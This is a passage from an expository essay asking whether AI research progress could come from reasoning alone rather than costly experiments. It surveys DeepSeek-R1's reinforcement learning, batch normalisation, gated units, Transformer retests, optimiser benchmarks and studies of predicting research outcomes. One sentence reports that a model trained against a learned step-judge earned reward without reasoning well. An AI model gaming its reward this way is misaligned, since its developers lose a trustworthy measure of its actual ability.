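For the small network, though, his results support the armchair-insight model more than his conclusion suggests. Every technique in the table would have run on 1989 hardware, although using all of them would have lengthened training from three days to about twelve. Nobody used the whole combination, and dropout did not appear for another 23 years. That delay is evidence against the historical claim but does not settle the forward-looking one.

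Karpathy was also choosing from a list of techniques that other people's experiments had already sorted. Even a brilliant researcher in 1989 would have lacked that list and had to test candidates one at a time, and twenty twelve-day runs would have occupied the workstation for eight months.

### Learning from answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a language model, the simplest version uses problems with checkable answers. A program can compare the final number in a mathematics solution with the correct one, or run code against tests. Nobody has to write a worked solution or judge the intermediate steps.

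OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known model of this type. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. o1's score rose smoothly with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the time it spent on each answer. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that OpenAI had published little about how the training worked.

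The Chinese company DeepSeek published far more about its own model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The experiment that isolates the method best is R1-Zero, which began with a pre-trained model of 671 billion weights and used no human examples of reasoning. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. In simplified form, each attempt earned a reward of 1 if its answer was correct and 0 if not, plus an equally weighted reward for putting the working and the answer in the required format. Leaving format aside, the training procedure then computed an "advantage" for every attempt:

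advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16

Suppose four attempts are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, and limits how much the model can change in each update.

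R1-Zero made more than five million attempts over 10,400 training steps. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when each question was scored on the most common of several answers. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to check its work and revisit doubtful steps without being shown how. DeepSeek's researchers described one such passage as an "aha moment" for themselves as well, which suggests that the method produced some results they had not foreseen.

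The components of reasoning models were already familiar. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had made reinforcement learning famous in 2016. In 2022 researchers showed that language models solve more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps, and a method called STaR trained models on their own written solutions, keeping only those that reached the right answer. Sequoia Capital's *Teaching LLMs to Reason Better by Thinking Longer*, which introduces an interview with three of o1's researchers, calls the combination of language models with AlphaGo-style learning a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. DeepSeek had published the advantage formula in earlier work, and lecture slides from Stanford (2026) describe R1-Zero as that algorithm "scaled up".

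### Why the method needed a strong model

This training could not have worked much earlier, partly because of how the advantage is calculated. If all 16 attempts at a question fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model with a 15.6% chance of success on each attempt gets at least one of the 16 right about 93% of the time (1 − 0.844^16). With a 0.1% chance, it does so less than 2% of the time, and most of the compute is wasted.

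DeepSeek's first experiments used models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that these "consistently failed" to improve meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the small models repeated themselves and could not make use of the extra working. The team saw clear gains only after moving to models with 32 billion weights or more. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate solutions written by a larger one, takes less compute than reinforcement learning. It also worked better at 32 billion weights, where a model trained on R1's solutions easily beat the same base model trained by reinforcement learning. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, treats the choice between the two methods as one that DeepSeek settled by experiment.

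| Base model | Training | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion weights | Reinforcement learning | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Reinforcement learning | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Imitating R1 | 72.6% |
| Qwen2-Math, 7 billion | Reinforcement learning | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | Reinforcement learning | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | Imitating R1 | 55.5% |
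| MiMo, 7 billion | Reinforcement learning | 56.4% |

Size alone does not explain the failures. DeepSeek's run on Qwen2-Math, a 7-billion-weight model specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3%, while a conventionally trained version scored 7.9%. Xiaomi's MiMo beat the 32-billion-weight model with less than a quarter of the weights, so what the base model learned in pre-training evidently matters a great deal. The 43.3% and 56.4% results come from *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's work.

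Some reports of success on small models are also unreliable. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several models that other groups had made by applying reinforcement learning to a distilled R1 model of 1.5 billion weights. Most showed no significant improvement over the model they started from. One group had claimed gains of 10 to 15% for its model, but these disappeared on retesting.

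Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's paper, that pre-trained models already have the potential for complex reasoning. They believe that unlocking it takes hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough compute. If they are right, someone who had the whole idea in 2019 would probably have tested it on the weak models of the time and seen it fail. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, eighteen months before o1. If it was already strong enough to serve as a base, cleverer researchers might have built a reasoning model about a year sooner.

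DeepSeek's failures show how hard it was to choose between plausible ideas in advance. The team tried two that worked less well than the simpler method. The first was to reward each correct step as well as the final answer, which should give the model more precise feedback. But it was hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and when a trained model did the judging, the model being judged could earn reward without reasoning well. The second was tree search, which had worked well in AlphaGo. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and the researchers could not train a good enough value function, a network that estimates how promising a partial solution is.

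### Plenty of ideas and no way to sort them

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a draft for a 2019 newsletter, argues that neural-network research had ideas all along but lacked results that could separate the good ones from the bad. With the right techniques, researchers could have produced impressive demonstrations on supercomputers years before AlexNet. But finding those techniques would have required running many failed prototypes on the same supercomputers, and nobody would pay for that without a demonstration. Progress had to wait until computing was so cheap that people with almost no funding could afford the failures. In terms of the *c*/*p* calculation, the fraction of ideas that worked stayed low, while cheaper hardware cut the cost of each test.

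Gwern adds that small-scale tests were misleading as well as expensive. When compute and data are scarce, a researcher gets better results by building in knowledge of the problem. General methods that will eventually win look worst at this stage, so they attract little money and continue to look bad. Krizhevsky and colleagues give an example in their prologue. Shortly before AlexNet, a leading computer-vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and others because, it said, a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most researchers in the field had wrongly concluded from the evidence they had that such a system needed careful design by hand.

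In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) finds the same pattern across seventy years of AI research. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built human understanding of the task into their systems. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation later overtook those systems. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with compute. *o1 a technical primer* presents o1 as a new example of this lesson because the model learned to search through possible solutions in its written working, without a separate search program.

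Sutton's essay is a strong argument against the version of the armchair-insight model in which progress comes from reasoning about a particular domain, such as edges in images or strategy in chess. It is a much weaker argument against reasoning about learning itself, which produced the LSTM, and Sutton wants researchers to look for "meta-methods" that can discover structure on their own. The two kinds of reasoning also overlap. A convolutional network, for example, has a built-in assumption that a filter useful in one part of an image will be useful elsewhere, and Sutton accepts convolution as one of the few notions that modern vision systems kept.

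Gwern challenges the historical claim more directly, because he denies that people could identify the good ideas by thinking. He even says that having backpropagation in the 1950s would have made little difference. That is hard to test, and Karpathy's experiment suggests that better techniques could at least have made small networks much more accurate. Gwern's explanation also leaves the forward-looking claim open. He writes that "humans just aren't smart enough" to invent everything without trial and error, or to prove without experiments that an idea will work, so someone who expects superhuman AI to do both could agree with his whole account of the past.

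### Knowing which old idea to scale

Cheap computing did not make the right choice obvious. Every entrant in the 2012 contest had the same photographs, and most laboratories could afford two gaming cards, but the runner-up still combined classifiers that worked on hand-designed features. Karpathy has recalled that around 2011 the field seemed short of algorithms, and that he would not have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger. If better-informed people misjudged what was missing, seeing that an old method needed more data and compute was itself a valuable insight. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues made a similar judgement when they spent years labelling ImageNet before anyone had shown what a neural network could do with it.

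Krizhevsky and colleagues acknowledge that AlexNet's design resembled one by Dan Cireşan and others, who had published fast convolutional networks for graphics processors in 2011. If Krizhevsky's team had never entered the contest, someone else would probably have achieved a similar result within a few years.

Ilya Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, described this history in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He agreed that compute was the bottleneck in the 1990s, when people with good ideas could run only small demonstrations "that did not convince anyone". He called the years from about 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies mostly enlarged a known recipe. He said computers are now so big that ideas are scarce again. He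 later clarified that he expects scaling to keep bringing improvements, but that something important will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

A return to research in this sense would not necessarily mean a return to armchair insight. Sutskever said that before scaling, people in machine learning "would just tinker with stuff" and look for interesting results. He thinks this tinkering can be affordable, and pointed out that AlexNet needed only two graphics processors and that o1 was not the most compute-intensive project of its time. But AlexNet was one of the largest convolutional networks anyone had trained, and o1's kind of reinforcement learning depends on a pre-trained base model, so the final experiment looks cheap only if the cost of pre-training is left out.

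Patel asked how Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, would know which of fifty ideas was the next great architecture without the compute that larger rivals have. Sutskever replied that it had enough compute to convince itself and others. He has an obvious interest in that answer, having raised $3 billion for a company whose strategy depends on new ideas. He said he chooses ideas by looking for simplicity, beauty and a correct analogy with the brain, and forms a "top-down belief" that sustains him when experiments fail. An experiment can fail because of a bug, he said, and researchers can't tell from the data alone whether to keep debugging or give up. He took the same attitude to value functions. When Patel mentioned DeepSeek's difficulties with them, Sutskever called pessimism about them a "lack of faith in deep learning" and predicted that they would prove useful.

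Ideas that had to wait for scale are the best argument for the armchair-insight model in the history of scaling. If an idea fails every test that current hardware can run, only reasoning can justify persisting with it, and a few people did persist with neural networks through decades of disappointing results. But the vision researchers who insisted on hand-designed systems were confident too, and so, presumably, were many people whose favourite methods never worked at any scale. Nobody has recorded how often equally confident and able researchers were wrong, so the success of those who persisted with neural networks doesn't show that they reasoned better.

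## Batch normalisation and gated activations: success without a sound explanation

Batch normalisation and gated linear units help test the model's second premise, that people can tell good ideas from bad ones by reasoning. Both methods work and became standard, but the inventors of batch normalisation gave an explanation that later failed, and the inventor of gated linear units gave none. Researchers have also retested dozens of published improvements under equal conditions and asked experts to predict the results of experiments. These tests provide part of a record missing from the history of scaling, of how often able people were confident and wrong.

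### How batch normalisation works

Networks usually train on mini-batches, small groups of examples that the computer processes together before each adjustment of the weights. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, added a step that standardises the total input to each unit across the mini-batch. The computer finds the mean μ and the variance σ² of that input over the examples, and then calculates for each example

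*x̂* = (*x* − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

*y* = γ × *x̂* + β

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β along with its weights, so it can undo the standardisation where that helps. Suppose a unit's inputs for four examples are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean and variance are both 5, so the standardised values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If every weight leading into the unit doubles, the inputs become 4, 8, 12 and 16, but the standardised values stay the same. After training, the network uses fixed averages from the training data, so its answer for one image doesn't depend on which other images are processed with it.

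Ioffe and Szegedy, who worked at Google, began from the established result that networks learn faster when their input data has a mean of zero and a variance of one. They reasoned that standardising the inputs to each inner layer should help too, since those inputs come from the layer below. They also argued that each time training adjusts the lower layers, the inputs to the higher layers change, and the higher layers have to adapt. They called this change "internal covariate shift" and designed batch normalisation to reduce it.

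Reasoning also helped with the details. Early experiments computed the normalisation separately from gradient descent, and the model blew up. Simple algebra shows how this can happen. Gradient descent keeps raising a unit's bias to lower the loss, but the normalisation subtracts each increase, so the loss stays the same while the bias grows without limit. Making the normalisation part of the network, so that the gradients account for it, removes the problem.

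An image-recognition network needed 31.0 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet without batch normalisation, and 13.3 million with batch normalisation alone. With batch normalisation, a learning rate five times higher and several other changes, it needed 2.1 million, about a fifteenth of the original number. The original network could not use that learning rate because its weights grew until the computer could no longer represent them.

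Ioffe and Szegedy checked their explanation by training a small digit-reading network and plotting the inputs to one typical unit over time. The inputs were much more stable with batch normalisation, and the network learned faster. The run took only about 2 × 10^12 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. It was enough to show that the method was promising, but it could not show that the stability caused the faster learning.

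### An experiment that put the instability back

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested whether batch normalisation works by keeping each layer's inputs stable. They trained three versions of an image-recognition network: one without batch normalisation, one with it, and one with random noise added after each batch-normalisation layer. The noise had a different mean and variance at every training step, so the inputs to the next layer kept shifting. The noisy version still trained almost as fast as the one with ordinary batch normalisation, although the noise should have removed the benefit if it came from stable inputs. It also trained much better than the plain network, whose inputs were more stable. Adding the same amount of noise to the plain network stopped it from learning at all.

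Internal covariate shift may mean something broader than a changing mean and variance, so Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much the slopes for one layer's weights changed when training updated the layers before it. By this measure, batch normalisation often made the shift worse. A 25-layer network without activation functions had almost no shift when trained without batch normalisation. Adding batch normalisation made the slopes before and after an update nearly unrelated, yet the network trained far better.

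Santurkar and colleagues argue that batch normalisation makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change. A slope measured at one point then remains a good guide after a large step, so higher learning rates are safe. They supported this with measurements and with proofs for a single normalised layer. They also found the effect with three other ways of rescaling the inputs, which worked about as well even though they left the inputs less stable than no normalisation did. They suggest that the benefit of batch normalisation may be "somewhat serendipitous".

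This is a difficulty for the second premise, because ranking ideas by reasoning requires some explanation of what makes training work. Someone who judged normalisation methods by how much they reduced internal covariate shift would have wrongly ranked all three alternatives below using no normalisation.

Ioffe and Szegedy's paper also contained a sound argument for batch normalisation. They proved that multiplying all the weights into a unit by a constant leaves its output unchanged, as in the example above, and that larger weights receive smaller slopes, so their growth slows down. They expected this to make higher learning rates safe, and it did. Their more famous argument was unsound, but nobody showed this until a separate set of experiments three years later.

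### Gated linear units

The Transformer contains feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In the ordinary version, the computer multiplies the list of numbers *x* that represents a token by a weight matrix *W*, applies an activation function such as ReLU, and multiplies the result by a second matrix *U*:

output = ReLU(*xW*) *U*

A gated linear unit adds a third matrix, *V*, and multiplies two versions of the input together, number by number:

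output = (*f*(*xW*) ⊗ *xV*) *U*

Suppose that for one hidden unit *xW* is 2 and *xV* is −3. If *f* is ReLU, the product of *f*(*xW*) and *xV* is −6. If *xW* is −1 instead, ReLU turns it into zero, so the product is zero whatever the value of *xV*. Gating goes back to the LSTM. Dauphin and colleagues later used gated linear units in convolutional language models, and Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, then tried them in the Transformer's feed-forward layers.

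Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared five gated layers, each with a different *f*, with three ordinary layers. Two of the functions, Swish and GELU, are smoother relatives of ReLU. Swish multiplies its input by the logistic function of that input, and GELU uses the cumulative normal distribution instead of the logistic function. A gated layer has three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut its hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of weights and the amount of computation the same as in an ordinary layer. The loss is measured on a task in which the model fills in missing stretches of text.

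| Layer | Function | Loss after 65,536 steps | Loss after 524,288 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 1.997 | 1.677 |
| Ordinary | GELU | 1.983 | 1.679 |
| Ordinary | Swish | 1.994 | 1.683 |
| Gated (GLU) | Logistic | 1.982 | 1.663 |
| Gated (bilinear) | None | 1.960 | 1.648 |
| Gated (ReGLU) | ReLU | 1.953 | 1.645 |
| Gated (SwiGLU) | Swish | 1.944 | 1.636 |
| Gated (GEGLU) | GELU | 1.942 | 1.633 |

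All five gated layers beat all three ordinary ones after full training. The best lowered the loss by 0.044. Judging by how fast the ReLU network's loss fell with longer training, that is equivalent to training for roughly a third longer, perhaps somewhat more. Each full run took about 22 hours on a cluster of 32 processor cores, so a large company could afford to confirm the idea, but doing so took far longer than Goodfellow's two minutes.

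The order of the results would have been hard to guess. The logistic function best fits the idea of a gate that opens and closes, because it gives a number between 0 and 1, like the gates in an LSTM, but it did worst of the five. Leaving out *f* did better, although nothing in the layer then resembles a gate. Swish was slightly worse than ReLU in an ordinary layer but better than ReLU in a gated one.

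Shazeer did not try to explain any of this, although papers in the field normally supply a reason. The paper's conclusion reads: "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." SwiGLU became a common choice in large language models anyway. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons for its success as poorly understood. It looks for an explanation in condition numbers, which measure how unevenly gradient descent makes progress in different directions. If that account holds up, the explanation will have come six years after the method.

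### Retesting changes to the Transformer

Finding out how often reasoned ideas fail requires testing many published ideas in the same way, rather than looking at two famous successes. At Google, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested dozens of changes to the Transformer this way in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*. They put each change into a model of about 223 million weights, trained it on roughly 34 billion tokens, and tested it on language understanding, summarising, question answering and translation. They kept the hyperparameters the same almost throughout because they thought a useful change should not depend on special settings.

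Most of the changes made no meaningful improvement. Fifteen of the 51 variants in their results finished pre-training with a lower loss than the baseline's 1.838, and five of those beat it by only about 0.01 or less. Five of the ten clearer improvements were the gated units that Shazeer had declined to explain. Three of the others, including the Switch Transformer, had many more weights than the baseline, and another was almost 40% slower.

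This count is a little unfair to the inventors. Some of the variants that lost, such as those that reuse the same weights in several layers, were meant to save memory and shouldn't be expected to lower the loss as well. But others were meant to improve results. The Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly, had been reported to outperform the ordinary Transformer. Narang and colleagues tried 25 further configurations of it. Only two did better than their first attempt, and the best had a loss of 2.265, compared with 2.182 for the baseline at the same point in training.

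Narang and colleagues considered several explanations for so many failures, including mistakes in their own code. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the implementations, and the six who replied all confirmed that the code was correct. They concluded that improvements often depend on details of the software and the task in which somebody first found them. Several of the changes that did help came from the codebase they used for the retest. An argument on paper usually leaves out such details, so we can't use it to predict whether they matter.

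Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 newer changes and a model of 1.2 billion weights. They scored the models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and used repeated runs to estimate how much scores vary by chance. Six changes appeared to help and six to hurt. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only two improvements remained. The better one raised average accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, but the other made training collapse in all three attempts at 3 billion weights. They tested every change with the baseline's settings, so careful tuning might have made a few of the failed changes work.

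Zhao and colleagues also tested a distinction that a theorist might have used to sort these ideas in advance. The standard Transformer uses a function called softmax to decide how much attention each token gives to the others. Some changes adjust softmax gently, while others replace it or alter it fundamentally. The only improvement that held up at both sizes came from the more radical group, although one might expect gentle changes to be safer. The worst failure also came from that group and lowered the score by 16 percentage points. That model's validation loss was only 2.4% above the baseline, so anyone who measured only the loss would have been misled, even after a real training run.

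### Optimisers and weak baselines

Optimisers are a better field for reasoning than architectures, because mathematicians have studied optimisation for centuries. AdamW, long the standard choice for language models, adjusts the step size for each weight separately according to that weight's recent slopes. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten rivals with published claims of a speed-up, nine of them by a factor of two or more. If these claims were all true, companies would have switched long ago, but few have.

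Wen and colleagues, at Stanford, compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. For every optimiser, including AdamW, they tuned one setting at a time until no further change helped. They measured speed-up as the number of tokens AdamW needed to reach a given loss, divided by the number the alternative needed. The highest speed-ups were 1.3 to 1.4, on the smallest models, and they fell to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion weights.

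A weak baseline explains much of the difference. Many of the earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. For a model of 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimiser with a well-chosen learning rate could therefore appear to double the speed of training even if it was no better than AdamW. The same thing had happened with variants of the GAN.

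Sophia shows how small the decisive details can be. Its design comes from Newton's method, a classic technique that uses the curvature of a function as well as its slope. Sophia's inventors had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their software did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW work best at an unusually low learning rate. With properly shuffled data, Wen and colleagues found no significant speed-up from Sophia on models below 0.5 billion weights, which nobody could have discovered by thinking about Newton's method.

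The fastest optimisers, such as Muon and SOAP, all treat a layer's weights as a matrix and adjust their gradients together, whereas AdamW treats every weight separately. Muon, for example, reshapes each step so that a few directions don't dominate it. Theory therefore pointed to the right family of methods, but the gains it predicted for some of them were much too large.

Researchers dispute whether even this gain shrinks in larger models. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that Muon, SOAP and a related optimiser keep a speed-up of about 1.4 times over well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights, provided that the settings are scaled suitably with model size. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) gives Muon an advantage of 1.4 to 1.7 times across most of the amounts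 of training data it covers. The more recent evidence therefore favours lasting gains, though smaller than the twofold speed-up that many papers had claimed. Specialists have needed several rounds of large experiments to settle whether a method speeds up training by 10% or 40%, so it seems unlikely that anyone could have settled it by reasoning alone.

### Predicting which idea will win

Published retests can't show what the inventors privately expected. A more direct way to measure foresight is to describe two ideas to somebody and ask which one did better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) did this with ideas from conference papers. (This is Jiaxin Wen of Berkeley, not Kaiyue Wen of the optimiser study.) Each question described a research goal and two methods, without their results. The right answer was the method that had won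 on more of the conference paper's benchmarks.

Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers who specialised in natural language processing to judge which idea was better in each of 45 pairs. Five of them judged each pair, always in a topic they knew, and a judgement took nine minutes on average. The majority of the five was right 48.9% of the time, which is no better than tossing a coin. The experts mostly agreed with one another, so they shared unhelpful intuitions rather than guessing. Taking only the best expert in each topic raised the figure to 60.0%, but this overstates their skill because Wen and colleagues chose the best experts by their scores on the same questions. The experts often chose the worse idea because its mathematics was more elaborate.

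With only 45 pairs, chance could move these percentages by about 15 points either way, so the experts' true accuracy may be 60%. But the result is hard to reconcile with anything close to the reliable foresight that the model's second premise requires.

Language models did no better at first. OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model of the time, performed at chance on the full set of 1,585 pairs even when it could consult earlier papers. Wen and colleagues then trained another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 older pairs with known results. With access to earlier papers, it got 77% right on the full set and 64.4% on the 45 pairs that the experts had judged. It also got 63.6% right on 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas, where it could not have seen the answers. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this result is encouraging but not conclusive.

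*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) followed this up with 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. A small 8-billion-parameter model trained on past results chose correctly 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, which had no such training. The dataset excluded pairs with nearly equal scores, so the task was easier than many choices researchers face. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites other work in which language models also picked the better of two options more often than chance.

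### Ratings before and after the experiments

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested experts' foresight about research ideas by having the ideas carried out. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some from other experts and some from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Si and colleagues then assigned 43 of these ideas at random to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each on the experiments and wrote up the results. Another group of experts rated the finished projects on scales from 1 to 10, without knowing where the ideas came from.

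| Rating | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Before the experiments, the experts clearly preferred the AI system's ideas to the human ones. Afterwards, the AI system's ideas scored slightly lower, though this difference could be due to chance. Apparently, the AI system's ideas had sounded more effective than they were.

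The average effectiveness rating of the human ideas barely changed, but an average can stay the same even when the ratings of individual ideas turn out badly wrong. Si and colleagues found that the ratings before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases. For the AI ideas, higher excitement ratings beforehand even went with somewhat lower ones afterwards.

The reviewers' comments help to explain this. Many early reviewers assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. One wrote, "This is pretty hard to predict." Later reviewers relied heavily on the measured results and noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that the early reviewers had overlooked. All the ideas concerned prompting, and today's AI systems are much stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the study is weak evidence about the quality of AI ideas now. It is better evidence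 that experts can tell little from a written proposal.

### Can foresight be improved?

A defender of the model can point out that a wrong explanation may still lead to a good method. Reasoning about internal covariate shift led Ioffe and Szegedy to standardise the inputs of inner layers, which cut training time by more than half. This supports the first premise, that good ideas come from reasoning, but not the second, because Ioffe and Szegedy learned from a training run that the idea was good.

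Another defence is that choosing between two published ideas is an unusually hard test. Most hopeless proposals never reach a conference, so the experts had to compare ideas that had already passed their inventors' own tests. They had nine minutes and a summary, and couldn't run even a small experiment. A researcher who can't rank two publishable methods may still be good at throwing out bad ones, which would save a great deal of compute. This is a fair objection, but the retests of Transformer changes support the same conclusion without those limits. The inventors had months to think, knew their methods intimately and had run experiments, and most of their improvements still failed to carry over to another setting.

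The success of the trained predictors is the strongest evidence on the other side, since it shows that the outcome of an experiment is at least partly predictable from a description. Take the earlier example in which one idea in fifty works, and suppose that a predictor classified good and bad ideas each with 77% accuracy. Of 50 ideas, it would pass an average of 0.77 good ones and about 11.3 bad ones. Researchers would then need about 16 tests for each success instead of 50, which would cut the compute for testing by about two thirds, but they would discard nearly a quarter of the good ideas. To raise the success rate to one in five, the predictor would have to be right about 92% of the time. Some AI research systems already work this way. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) describes ForeAgent, which predicts which solutions will do better and then runs experiments to verify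 the prediction.

Whether these predictors reason is less clear. GPT-4.1 learned from 6,000 results of past experiments, so its skill is closer to research taste than to armchair insight. When Wen and colleagues trained it to write out its reasoning before answering, accuracy fell to about 48%. Mule and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning. Their model gave reasons and reached 71.35%, well above GPT-5 but about six points below the version that only gave an answer. The results still bear on the forward-looking claim, because they show that records of old experiments contain usable information about new methods, at least when the new methods resemble the old ones and run at a similar scale.

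Intelligence may also affect how much a predictor can learn from such records. Wen and colleagues trained two models on the same 6,000 pairs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 77.0%, while that of GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%, as we would expect from the third premise. But GPT-4.1 had also been trained on almost three more years of AI research, and Wen and colleagues suspect that both its greater ability and the additional research contributed. To separate these effects, researchers would have to train models of different ability on the same literature and compare their predictions.

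## The Transformer: one architecture and most of the measured gain

Most of the changes to the Transformer that Google and Tencent retested made little difference, and even the best gated layer helped only about as much as a third more training. Gains this small can't easily explain the best-known estimate of progress, that language models in 2023 needed about 22,000 times less compute than roughly a decade earlier for the same performance. Researchers at MIT attribute most of the gain they can account for to the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer. They found that the gain from this switch depends on how much compute the Transformer gets.

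### From translation to the Transformer

Around 2014, neural translation systems used two recurrent networks. One compressed the source sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and the other wrote the translation from that list. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio suspected that the list was a bottleneck, because a sentence of forty words had to fit into the same space as a sentence of five. They let the second network draw on every source word each time it chose the next word, giving more weight to the relevant ones. This mechanism, called attention, helped most with long sentences, as would be expected if the list was a bottleneck.

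These systems still had to process words one at a time, in order, which wastes a chip that can do thousands of operations at once. Jakob Uszkoreit, a researcher at Google, thought attention could replace recurrence altogether. In 2016 he and three colleagues had used attention without a recurrent network to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and their system did very well with far fewer weights than competing systems.

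According to the Financial Times feature *Transformers*, Uszkoreit and two colleagues, Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin, reasoned that processing a whole sentence at once would make a system faster and more accurate. They tried early prototypes on English–German translation and found the idea worked. Noam Shazeer, who later tested the gated layers, overheard Uszkoreit and Vaswani talking in a hallway and joined them.

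Eight people wrote the resulting paper, "Attention Is All You Need" (2017). Its contribution note credits Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrence, Shazeer with several central parts of the design, and Niki Parmar with building and testing countless variants. At an NVIDIA panel in 2024, Llion Jones recalled that the team had removed parts of the model to see how much worse it would get, and was surprised when it got better without its convolutions. The central idea came from an argument, but the team needed experiments to find out which other parts they could remove.

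### How attention works

The computer multiplies the list of numbers that represents a token by three weight matrices to produce three new lists, called the query *q*, the key *k* and the value *v*. It then compares the query of token *i* with the key of every token *j* by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results, which gives the dot product *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ. With *d* as the length of each query, the full calculation is

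score(*i*, *j*) = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*

weight(*i*, *j*) = e^score(*i*, *j*) / (sum of e^score(*i*, *m*) over all tokens *m*)

output(*i*) = sum over all tokens *j* of weight(*i*, *j*) × *v*ⱼ

The middle line is the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Researchers usually write all three lines as softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*, where *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables of the queries, keys and values of all the tokens.

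Suppose the network is processing "it" in a sentence about a cat, and the scores are 2 for "cat", 1 for "slept" and 0 for "because". The weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values were the single numbers 10, 0 and −10, the output would be about 5.8, so it would depend mostly on "cat". In an actual Transformer, each value is a list of numbers, and each layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own weight matrices.

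The division by √*d* came from an argument much like Hochreiter's about vanishing gradients. If the numbers in the queries and keys vary independently around zero with a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of *d*. The original design set *d* to 64, so a typical score would be about 8 in size. A gap of 8 between two scores gives one token nearly 3,000 times the weight of the other. The softmax's slope there is only about 0.0003, so the network would learn very slowly. Dividing by √64 brings typical scores down to about 1.

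Attention also shortens the path that error signals travel. In a recurrent network, a signal from the thousandth token has to pass back through 999 steps to reach the first, but in an attention layer it takes one step. However, the computer has to compare every token with every other, which takes a million comparisons for a text of 1,000 tokens. These comparisons don't depend on each other's results, so a graphics processor can do many of them at once.

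The designers had to settle other choices by trial. Attention does not account for word order, so they added a signal for each token's position, and two different kinds of signal worked about equally well. A single head did worse than eight, but too many heads also hurt performance, and the argument for attention does not determine the best number.

### Where the 22,000-fold estimate comes from

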